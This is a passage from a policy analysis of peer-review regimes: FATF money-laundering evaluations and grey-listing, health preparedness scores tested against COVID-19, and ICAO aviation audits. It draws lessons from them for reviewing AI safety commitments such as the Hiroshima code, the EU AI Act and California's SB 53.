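All these experiments test one early step, when a prospective customer asks a firm for its services. An agent who promises anonymity by email might still demand a passport before filing the papers. The researchers reduced this risk by asking again when a reply didn't mention documents. A little evidence also comes from real purchases. In Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, Sharman recounts how an American radio journalist bought two companies in 2012. The firm in Belize asked for identification, and the one in Delaware did not.

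The emails can also make a firm look more compliant than it is, because a firm that asks for a passport may accept a forged one. They test one rule well, but they can't show whether investigators later find a company's owner or whether criminals launder less money. A country could therefore pass even if its police and courts did nothing.

Non-replies are also hard to interpret, because a firm may have quietly screened out a suspicious customer. To check, the team sent a harmless question to the agents who had never answered, and more than 90% ignored that too. Most non-replies therefore had nothing to do with risk, though the lower reply rates for the corruption and terrorism emails show that some did.

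### Deception and its costs

The shell-company experiment depended on lying to people who had not agreed to take part. Findley and colleagues reply that firms would not honestly report their own rule-breaking, that each answer took an agent three to five minutes, and that they destroyed all information that could identify a firm. They had approval from a university ethics board and bought no companies, since signing legal papers in a false name would have been a crime. They estimate that the first round took roughly 140 to 230 hours of agents' time in total, which seems a small burden for learning whether a worldwide rule works. In the bank study they add that research ethics should give weight to holding rich and powerful organisations to account.

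Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so the bank experiment used real companies, researchers' real names and true revenue figures. The researchers concealed only that they were running a study. They didn't approach banks in the sanctions experiment, where they impersonated real people.

The choice of "risky" customers raises another ethical problem, which the researchers' replies don't address. Most Lebanese consultants who work for Muslim charities have nothing to do with terrorism. FATF's guidance does treat such details as warning signs, but rewarding firms for turning these customers away could encourage discrimination. It would be safer to grade firms on whether they identify every customer.

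Firms may also learn to recognise the test. The researchers left about three months between emails to the same firm and varied the senders, but some agents still suspected a scam. The poor results in 2020 and 2021 suggest that agents hadn't learnt to spot the emails despite the publicity for the book. However, they had little reason to try, because the researchers never named anyone. If FATF used such tests for its grades, governments and trade associations would have a strong incentive to circulate descriptions of them. This might do little harm when a rule covers every customer, since an agent who fears a test can ask everyone for identification. Recognition would matter more in a seeded test of an AI regulator, which may deal with only a few developers and could notice an unusual case at once.

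## What public listing does to the countries rated

A bad FATF evaluation can put a country on a public list. Many governments believe that being listed drives away foreign money, and they have changed a lot of laws out of fear of this. Researchers disagree about how much money leaves, and they have hardly any evidence on whether listed countries end up with less money laundering.

### From a bad grade to a public list

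Countries whose grades meet the highest follow-up thresholds go to the International Co-operation Review Group, FATF's body for close monitoring. A government can also nominate another country, for example one that has seriously weakened its laws or keeps refusing requests for help. In a review of its procedures that began in 2019, FATF rejected a proposal to lower the thresholds, a change that could have exposed some major economies to listing.

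FATF does not put every country that meets a threshold under active review. Under criteria FATF (2024) announced in October, the country must also be a FATF member, be a high-income country with more than two banks, or have financial assets above $10 billion. The asset minimum was previously $5 billion, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). FATF normally does not review the UN's least developed countries unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and it can give those it does review more time.

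The table shows what happens next under FATF's fifth-round procedures.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Observation | The country works on its Key Recommended Actions, normally for a year, without appearing on a public list |
| First review | Experts from other countries report on its progress. If it has fully or largely completed the actions, it leaves the process |
| Grey list | Otherwise the experts draw up a new plan with deadlines, the government commits to it at a high political level, and FATF names the country in public |
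| Black list | If the government won't commit or falls too far behind, FATF asks members to have their banks take extra care with the country. If that fails, it can call for countermeasures, such as restrictions on transactions |

FATF (2025) says that during the observation year, other members of its network help the country fix its weaknesses. Listing therefore rarely surprises the authorities. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), its grey-list statement of June 19, covers countries as different as Monaco, Vietnam and Yemen. Calls for countermeasures are much rarer, and for most of the list's history they have applied only to North Korea and Iran. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* says that Iran committed to reforms in June 2016, that its plan expired in January 2018, and that its progress was still inadequate in October 2019.

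To leave the grey list, a country must complete its plan and then host a team of at least five people, normally for two days. The team meets a minister, officials and private firms to confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last. The team's members must already have been following the country's progress, so they know the case well but are also judging work they helped to supervise. Effectiveness grades stay fixed until the next full evaluation, so a country can leave the list with the same grades that led to its listing.

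### Faster legislation

The best evidence that listing works concerns laws. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that FATF gets its power from banks. Foreign banks treat the list as a sign of risk and make business with a listed country slower and more expensive. Local banks then press their government to meet FATF's demands.

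Julia Morse, a political scientist and former FBI analyst, later described the results in a talk at UCLA's Burkle Center. In 2009 only about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism, and six years later more than 100 did. None of the countries that FATF went on to list had such a law in 2009, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. Within 60 months of being listed, nearly all had passed one, while an unlisted country had about a 25% chance of doing so over the same length of time. The countries that depended most on cross-border banking moved fastest.

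The two groups differed from the start. FATF listed many of these countries partly because they lacked such laws, and it made passing them a condition of getting off the list. But this makes the speed of the change more striking, because the worst performers overtook countries such as Germany and Brazil. Listing seems to get countries to pass the laws FATF asks for.

The pressure from a listing can build over time, as it did in the Philippines. Foreign banks' lending to the country changed little when FATF put it on the grey list, but fell sharply as it stayed there and FATF threatened a worse listing. Remittances to the country also became more expensive to send, and the firms that handle them lobbied for reform. Turkey responded to its listing so slowly that FATF also had to threaten it with suspension.

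### How much money leaves

Morse's explanation holds only if banks move money away from listed countries, or at least make governments think they will. Using data for 2010 to 2015, Morse estimated that listing cut foreign bank lending by about 15%.

In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found a much broader effect. Their main problem was that a country with weak controls often has other troubles that put off investors. They started with 2,842 possible control variables, including American interest rates, growth forecasts and credit ratings, in many combinations. An algorithm picked the variables that best predicted capital flows and those that best predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding both sets constant.

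Kida and Paetzold's sample covered 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, of which 28 had been on the list at some point between 2000 and 2017. Capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP in the period from three quarters before listing to three quarters after. Only 25% of emerging and developing countries had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The estimate was 4.8% with a window of one quarter on each side and 8.2% with four. Observations around a listing made up only 0.7% of the data, so a few unusual cases could have had a large influence. Kida and Paetzold tried to correct for this by adding artificial observations resembling the real ones, but that can't supply information about listings that never happened.

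A more recent estimate is at most about a third as large. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) applied similar methods to 86 countries, 45 of them listed, and found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This suggests that the listing itself reduces flows, in addition to any effect of the bad news in the evaluation.

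The result depends heavily on the control variables, however. With controls only for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes over time, the fall in bank inflows was not statistically significant. Adding economic controls made it larger and clearer. This would be expected if other economic changes had been hiding the effect, but readers have to trust that the algorithm chose the right controls. The data also leave out informal transfer systems and cryptocurrencies, which may have carried some of the missing money.

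Other researchers have found little or no effect. One team reran Morse's analysis and noticed that gaps in the economic data had reduced the sample to ten countries. In a simpler model that could use 135 countries, the estimated fall in bank lending shrank to 2% or 3% and was no longer statistically significant. The team then extended the data to 2020, used a newer method, and again found no clear effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. But the new estimate for quarterly bank lending was compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, so it does not rule out the 15% fall that Morse reported.

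Studies of other kinds of flow also report mixed results. Collin, Cook and Soramäki, in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used records from SWIFT, the messaging network that connects banks. They found that other countries sent 7% to 10% fewer payments to a country after it was listed, but they found only limited evidence of an effect on trade. *The impact of blacklists on external deposits* reports effects that were often zero, sometimes negative and occasionally positive. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a report from La Trobe University in Australia, found negative correlations mainly between 2008 and 2015 and some positive ones later.

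Public listing seems more likely to reduce capital inflows modestly than to leave them unchanged, especially in emerging economies open to trade and foreign capital. The IMF paper's estimate of 7.6% looks too high to apply generally.

Governments may respond to the threat of economic harm from listing even if it is exaggerated. People who help banks screen customers told the team that reran Morse's analysis that FATF's list was one of a great many and that their systems did not give it much weight. A standard 107-question questionnaire that large international banks use to check other banks had no question about the list. Yet officials and business groups in several countries have pushed for reform because they feared being listed. The La Trobe report found that governments and businesses use the prospect of economic harm to get laws passed.

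### Laws, easy cases and results

None of these studies shows that listing reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say their findings do not address this question. Morse told the Burkle Center that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later had fewer and less deadly attacks, but added that the laws may not be the cause, because a government worried enough to pass them is probably taking other measures too. Morse also said that good data on money laundering don't exist.

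FATF's plans for listed countries cover the work of supervisors, police and prosecutors as well as laws. South Africa's plan of February 2023, for example, called for a sustained increase in investigators' requests for financial intelligence and in prosecutions of serious and complex money laundering. FATF took the country off the list in October 2025.

Such targets are easier to meet with some cases than with others. Suppose a prosecutor has two years to show an increase and only enough staff for one of two plans. The first is to pursue a network of companies that moves bribes through five countries, which could take four years and end in acquittal. The second is to add a laundering charge whenever a drug dealer has paid cash into a bank account. The second plan might produce 50 convictions before the deadline, but it would leave the bribery network in place. Even an honest prosecutor would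 feel pressure to choose it, because the finance ministry and the banks want the country off the list.

South Africa's plan guarded against this by specifying serious and complex cases, and the fifth round emphasises major risks for the same reason. But people still have to decide what counts as complex, and a two-day visit gives them little time to examine case files. A one-year observation period also favours passing laws, which is quicker than training investigators.

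The evidence that countries game the process comes mostly from case studies. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance and damage their economies. Governments also hire consultants to prepare them for reviews, although a consultant may improve a country's controls as well as its paperwork. Researchers would learn more by comparing the kinds of cases countries prosecuted before, during and after listing.

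### Lost bank accounts and frozen charities

Banks can respond to risk by leaving a country, a practice known as "de-risking". Morse said that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks might now have one, which can charge more because it has no competitors. Vanuatu and Nauru each spent some time with no international bank. FATF's list was only part of the reason, since banks also faced stricter capital rules and higher costs for checking customers, and Nauru was under separate American restrictions.

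Some of the damage seems to outlast the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of their losses after a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This is unfair to countries that have done what FATF asked, and it weakens the reward for doing so.

Listing mainly hurts poorer countries. FATF had listed a total of 87 countries by June 2025, most of them in the Global South, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. FATF's 2024 criteria should spare some of the poorest. FATF has also told banks to judge customers by their individual risk instead of cutting off entire countries, but it can't order a bank to keep an unprofitable customer.

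FATF's standards have also given governments cover for restricting charities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, FATF called non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. In December 2020, Turkey passed a law that it presented as a response to its FATF evaluation. The law let the interior minister suspend board members of associations if they faced terrorism charges, which prosecutors had often brought against government critics. In the same month, Uganda, which was then on the grey list, froze the bank accounts of several civil society groups over alleged terrorist financing, weeks before a national election. Both governments might have acted without FATF.

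FATF removed the phrase "particularly vulnerable" from its Recommendation on non-profits in 2016, and in 2021 it began a study of the unintended consequences of its standards. When it put Turkey on the grey list that October, it urged the country to supervise charities according to risk. In November 2023 it revised the Recommendation again. Countries must now identify which non-profits are at risk of terrorist abuse and apply focused, proportionate measures to them, without unduly disrupting legitimate work.

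This is a clear improvement, since a government can no longer credibly claim that FATF requires it to restrict every charity. But six Recommendations carry extra weight in follow-up, and they include those on the crime of terrorist financing and on sanctions against terrorists but not the one on non-profits. A government that wants to avoid the list therefore still has more to fear from looking weak on terrorism than from treating charities badly.

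### Why banks pay attention

FATF's list has no direct legal force over banks, and the grey list does not restrict transactions. Banks care about being exposed to listed countries because their own regulators punish them for failing to check customers. Morse put the fines for such failures at close to $2 billion in 2021. A bank that serves a listed country has to spend more on checks and risks a fine if it misses something, so it may raise its prices or leave. A review of AI oversight would need a comparable group of firms with their own reasons to act on its ratings.

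The pressure also depends on how easily banks can do without the country. A large international bank can stop serving Nauru at almost no cost. It can hardly stop dealing in dollars, so most banks would probably have to carry on much as before even if FATF put the United States on the grey list.

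## Reviews of preparedness for rare disasters in health and aviation

People launder money every day, so FATF's assessors always have recent cases to examine. AI catastrophes would be rare, and a country might go many years without one whether or not its oversight worked. Reviewers of public health and air safety already face this problem. They grade countries between disasters, and later epidemics and crashes provide some evidence of whether the grades were accurate.

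### How little a quiet decade proves

Suppose a country has the same chance *p* of a disaster every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* years without a disaster is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The result is the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk. For long records it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

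| Years without a disaster | Shortcut (3/*n*) | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

A country with a yearly disaster risk of about one in four would still have a 5% chance of a disaster-free decade, so such a decade can't rule out a risk that high, though it doesn't mean the risk is likely to be that high. A disaster-free decade also does little to distinguish good regimes from bad ones. A country with a yearly risk of 2% has an 82% chance of one, and a country with a yearly risk of 10% has a 35% chance.

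Combining records from several countries helps only to a limited extent. Twenty countries with ten disaster-free years each give 200 country-years and an upper bound of 1.5% on the annual risk, but only if they all have the same risk and their disasters are independent. Disasters would not be independent in countries that use the same few AI models, because one faulty model could harm all of them at once. The risk also changes as models become more capable, so the absence of a disaster in 2024 is weak evidence about the risk in 2027.

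### Two scores for epidemic preparedness

The International Health Regulations require countries to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. In 2016 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) to assess these abilities across 19 technical areas. A country volunteers and grades itself, and a team of outside experts then goes through the grades with its officials.

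WHO meant the JEE to give each country a baseline for measuring its own progress, not to rank countries. Researchers have ranked them anyway, by averaging scores for the 19 areas into a "ReadyScore" from 0 to 100. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 54 across 96 countries, with Canada highest at 93.

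The Global Health Security Index, by contrast, is meant for comparing countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Their researchers answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries from published information, so they don't need a government's cooperation. In the first edition, published in October 2019, the average score was 40.2 out of 100, and the United States came first with 83.5. COVID-19 began spreading at about the same time, so the researchers could not have adjusted the scores to fit how countries fared in the pandemic.

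### Early comparisons with COVID-19

Haider and colleagues tested both scores in the first half of 2020, starting with how quickly countries found their first case. By February 20, 26 countries other than China had reported cases, all linked to travel from China. The median time from December 31 to finding the first case was 26 days for the 13 countries rated "most prepared" on the index, 30 days for the 11 in the middle group, and 27 days for the two rated "least prepared".

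The amount of air travel from affected Chinese cities mattered much more than preparedness. An estimate of each country's risk of importing the virus explained 33% of the variation in detection times, or 63% without Nepal, an outlier, and the preparedness scores added little to that.

This test could easily miss the benefit of good surveillance, because a country that failed to notice its first infections would not be among the 26. Only two "least prepared" countries were included. The others may have had few infected visitors or may have failed to detect them. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when the virus arrived in each country.

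More surprisingly, countries with higher scores had reported more deaths per million people by July 1, 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE. In a regression that included the share of people aged 65 and over, neither score predicted deaths. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

This is weak evidence that the scores were worthless, because July 2020 was early in the pandemic and the researchers used reported deaths. A country that tests few people reports few COVID-19 deaths even if many people die of the disease.

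### Later comparisons, with better data

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom for longer. Early in the pandemic, countries with better index scores tended to have more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with better scores tended to have fewer deaths. Whether better scores were associated with more or fewer deaths therefore depended on the study's cutoff date.

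Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, examined why countries with higher preparedness scores appeared to fare worse. They used several statistical methods and data on excess mortality, or deaths above the number normally expected. They attributed most of the puzzle to misclassified deaths, older populations and the epidemic's earlier arrival in highly developed countries.

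*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) shows the effect of correcting the death figures one step at a time. The table gives the ratio of death rates for each 10% increase in the index, 300 days after a country's first reported case, with pre-pandemic income held constant. A ratio below 1 means lower death rates in better-prepared countries.

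| Death rate used | Ratio | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for under-counting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for under-counting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The last row shows a fall of about 10%, on the edge of statistical significance. After only 100 days, the fall was 16% and statistically clearer. The study found stronger effects for JEE scores, especially the score for detecting outbreaks, which had a ratio of 0.73.

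As the study's title indicates, better-prepared countries also recorded their infections and deaths more completely. In AI, too, a regulator that requires developers to report incidents will have more incidents on record than one that doesn't, and a naive comparison would make its country look more dangerous.

The scores may mostly measure wealth rather than preparedness. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared excess deaths in 59 countries from 2020 to 2024, using each country's 2015 to 2019 trend to estimate deaths without the pandemic. Countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced economies and emerging markets were analyzed separately, the relation was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. The paper concludes that the index is more useful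 as a sign of a country's general capacity than for predicting deaths among similar countries.

Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, so this result doesn't show that preparedness made no difference. The sample leaned towards richer countries because many poorer ones lack complete death records. The researchers used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic, so the study was not a strict test of prediction.

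The reversed relation looks like an artefact. The expected relation is probably real but modest, and researchers have trouble separating it from the effect of wealth. Holding income constant may even remove part of the relation, since laboratories and epidemiologists cost money. The scores might help a donor decide which countries need a laboratory, but they are a poor way to predict which of two rich countries will do better in a pandemic.

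COVID-19 also tested only one part of preparedness, the response to an epidemic that has already started. Every country faced the same virus at roughly the same time, so researchers could compare government responses, but they could learn almost nothing about which countries were good at preventing a new epidemic. Deaths depended partly on political decisions, such as when to close schools, that health experts visiting years earlier could hardly have foreseen.

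### Exercises and reviews after real outbreaks

WHO's framework for monitoring the health regulations already had two voluntary tools that come closer to testing performance. In a simulation exercise, officials act out their response to an invented outbreak. In an after-action review, the people who handled a real outbreak work out what went well and badly. In July 2020 WHO added guidance for "intra-action" reviews, which countries hold during an emergency. It issued a third edition of the JEE in 2022.

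Exercises and reviews of real outbreaks can find faults that a score based on plans and staffing would miss. For example, an exercise might show that a laboratory needs nine days to return a result that should take two under the national plan. A review after a small measles outbreak might show the same delay without an invented scenario.

However, officials know that nobody will die in an exercise. A health minister who follows scientific advice in a two-day exercise may not follow it when that means closing every restaurant in the country. A government that designs its own exercise can also choose one it expects to pass. It would be safer to let outside reviewers choose the scenario and keep it secret until the day, as in a seeded test.

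### What aviation's "effective implementation" measures

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has audited countries' safety oversight since 1999. The audits assess the government's work, so a serious finding doesn't necessarily mean that the country's airlines are unsafe. By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

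From 2022 to 2024, auditors worked from a list of 790 questions and marked each as satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. If they cannot get enough evidence that a country complies, they record a deficiency, much as FATF's assessors do. The country's score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is the share of applicable questions marked satisfactory. A country with 700 applicable questions and 480 satisfactory answers would score 69%, about the world average.

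ICAO's method is almost the opposite of FATF's, because it counts deficiencies and gives each question equal weight in the overall score. This makes the score easier to check and probably more consistent between auditors. But a country loses as many points for failing to publish its differences from international standards as for failing to inspect an airline's maintenance. To reduce this problem, ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most for safety.

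Despite its name, ICAO's effective implementation score is closer to technical compliance plus activity than to FATF's "effectiveness", and no part of it depends on how many planes crash. In its catalogue of indicators, ICAO classes the score as "activity-related" and describes it as an indication of how far a country complies with ICAO's provisions.

However, the audits do separate laws from enforcement. ICAO sorts the questions into eight "critical elements", which run from passing an aviation law to getting safety problems fixed. The table shows the average scores of 159 countries.

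| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Authorities with adequate staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools for staff and industry | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
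| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

Countries scored highest on law and lowest on fixing the problems they find, and they hardly improved at fixing them in ten years. Scores on the first five elements, which are mostly about building a system, rose by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 points for the last three, which are about using it.

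The gap is much wider in some regions. In 2024, countries in ICAO's Western and Central African region averaged 83% on law and 36% on resolving safety issues, while those in its European and North Atlantic region averaged 85% and 70%. A review of statutes alone would have found almost no difference between the two regions.

### Whether the audit score predicts accidents

ICAO has long presented the score as a warning sign of accidents. Werfelman (2012), in *Monitoring Safety*, quotes an ICAO report as saying that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates", but gives no figure for the strength of the correlation. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2013) says the audit results have "been shown to be a leading safety indicator".

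The regional figures fit this claim. Africa scored below the world average in the audits, and in 2010 it had 16.8 accidents per million departures, compared with 4.0 worldwide. But Africa had only 17 accidents that year, on about 3% of the world's flights, and its countries differ from richer ones in much more than their inspectors. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) found that countries with generally more effective governments tend to get higher audit scores. Better government could also bring better airports and rescue services, which would reduce deaths even if the audited inspectors contributed nothing. Limited evidence suggests that the relation holds regardless of a country's wealth and the size of its airline industry.

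ICAO also compares the actual number of fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection based on the lowest yearly accident rate from before 2000 and the growth in traffic. The actual number is far lower. ICAO credits this partly to its audits and partly to better technology and other safety work. The comparison can't be used to separate their effects, because the projection assumes that aircraft would have become no safer after 1999 without the audits. As with FATF's reviews, there is also no unreviewed group for comparison.

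Countries' scores change a lot between audits. Over ten years, scores rose in 50 repeat audits, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO treats the average net gain of about 5 points as a sign that the programme works. But swings this large suggest either that oversight can deteriorate quickly or that scores depend partly on the auditors and the questions they cover. Both are reasons not to rely on an old score.

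Fatal accidents are too rare for a single country's accident figures to show reliably how safe its aviation is. ICAO reported 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures worldwide in 2025. At that rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would have one fatal accident about every 91 years on average. A country with the same traffic but ten times the accident rate would average one about every nine years, and would still have a one-in-three chance of a decade without any.

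Even worldwide totals are erratic. Fatal air accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. A reviewer could have reported a great improvement or a deterioration, depending on whether they counted accidents or deaths.

### Choosing earlier links and checking them

When the final outcome is this rare, a review has to grade earlier steps, as FATF does with its Immediate Outcomes. The choice of steps matters. In Jang and colleagues' analysis of 2021, only two of the index's six parts, early detection and a country's general risk environment (conditions such as political stability), had a statistically significant relation with lower excess mortality. The 2024 study of under-counted deaths also found its strongest effect for detection. These are correlations among countries that differ in many ways, but they favour grading whether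 an AI regulator notices problems early over whether it has published a plan for them.

Reviewers then need to check the links against real events. Aviation can do this better than most fields because it had 85 accidents in 2025, most of which killed nobody. But the most frequent kinds of accident can differ from the deadliest. Seven accidents in 2025 involved planes running off a runway, and only one of these caused fatal injuries. A single accident in which a working aircraft flew into terrain or another obstacle accounted for more than 10% of the year's deaths. A reviewer who tracked the total number of accidents would mostly be tracking the milder kinds. ICAO therefore concentrates on five types of accident that have historically killed the most people. Reviewers of AI could similarly choose near misses by how bad they might have become.

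Reviewers should also decide in advance what would count as a failure of their grades. After COVID-19, researchers could choose between reported and excess deaths, between several dates, and between different adjustments for age and income, and these choices changed how well preparedness grades appeared to predict outcomes. An AI review could publish the measures for testing its grades along with the grades themselves. After any serious incident, reviewers could check whether the country's last report had identified the weakness involved. This would be useful even after a single incident, when there is too little data for a correlation.

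Such checks depend on somebody investigating the incident properly. Of the eight areas that ICAO audits, accident investigation has the lowest average score, at 56%. Many countries lack the laws, staff and money for it. Before a country has a serious incident, an AI review should therefore grade its ability to investigate incidents.

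## What AI safety commitments and current reviews measure

FATF's assessors and ICAO's auditors grade countries against standards that nearly every government has accepted, but AI has no such standard yet. Companies have made voluntary promises, a few legislatures have passed binding laws, and outsiders have built scorecards that mostly grade what companies and governments have written down. Several authors have proposed reviewing countries the way FATF does, but no government appears to have acted on these proposals.

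### Who has promised what

A review could draw on at least five sets of commitments as of late 2026.

| Commitment | Who is to do what | Does it bind? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Developers of advanced AI take 11 actions, such as finding and reducing risks and reporting publicly | No | The OECD publishes companies' reports but does not verify their substance |
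| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies publish safety frameworks and hold back models whose risks exceed limits they have set | No | No official body |
| International network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Public institutes work together on testing advanced models | No | Nobody reviews the members |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | Yes | The European AI Office |
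| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers report critical safety incidents, and the large ones publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | State officials receive the reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties |

The G7 launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published the code that October. It then asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, for ways to monitor how companies apply the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). In response, the OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025 that companies answer in public. It replaced the questionnaire with a simpler version on May 28, 2026.

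At the relaunch, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to fill in the new version. They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the list, though they can still file a report. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 31 reports arrived between June and September, so at least 20 of the organisations that pledged had not yet filed one. The OECD will analyse all reports it receives by January 15, 2027.

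Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check whether a company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD can remove a company from its public list if the company acts inconsistently with its report, but the rules don't assign anyone to look for such conduct.

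At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to state which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Each company chooses its own limits and can change them later, so it could keep its promise while becoming less careful.

The network of safety institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members can help each other test models, but most can't act on what they find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked at evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions and found that only the European AI Office had enforcement powers. The British institute, for example, tests models that companies choose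 to submit and cannot make a company change them.

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of such models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine these providers.

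The act contains little detail on how to do the testing. A separate Code of Practice is much more detailed, but as Schwab and colleagues point out, it binds only the companies that signed it. The EU had planned to replace the code with formal technical standards for these models, but none existed by the end of July 2026.

SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and California can penalise them for breaking it. This makes part of the Seoul promise enforceable in court, although each company still writes its own framework.

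Four of the five sets of commitments require companies, rather than governments, to act. This is awkward for a peer review of countries, because a government cannot break a promise that only a company made. Reviewers could still ask whether the government knows if its companies are keeping their promises, and what it does when they aren't.

### Scorecards for companies

The Hiroshima reports are the closest thing to an official international review. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 reports that companies had filed by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the people involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Thirteen described company-wide practices, one focused on a specific model, and ten covered both, so readers would struggle to compare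 them.

Most answers were too general to verify. Companies often did not say whether they had adopted a practice or only planned to. They described programmes for attacking their own models to find flaws, but rarely gave error rates or other figures that would show whether the programmes worked. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something without asking how. The framework was meant to document and compare practices, not to evaluate their effectiveness.

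The 2026 version makes it easier to count answers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with some independence. Of the 26 reporting organisations that build or deploy agents, 20 said they had specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight described risk assessments that also covered the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. Both figures count self-reported practices, so even if all 26 organisations reported such assessments next year, readers would not know whether the agents had caused less damage.

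Researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring or ranking the reports, and some of the people they consulted objected. The objections are understandable, since a score based on unverified answers would reward good writing. But Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist comparison because it could expose weaknesses. They suggest the more modest change of having each report list which parts an outsider had audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. This would help readers tell audited answers from the rest, which they can't currently do.

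FATF replaced self-reports with outside examiners within months, but the Hiroshima process still relies on self-reports after almost two years. One difference is that FATF's members were governments reviewing each other, while the OECD depends on companies that can stop taking part. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire had filled it in by the time of the study.

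The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas, but the panel criticised it for "questionable military engagements". *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that the industry as a whole did badly on existential threats, meaning those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

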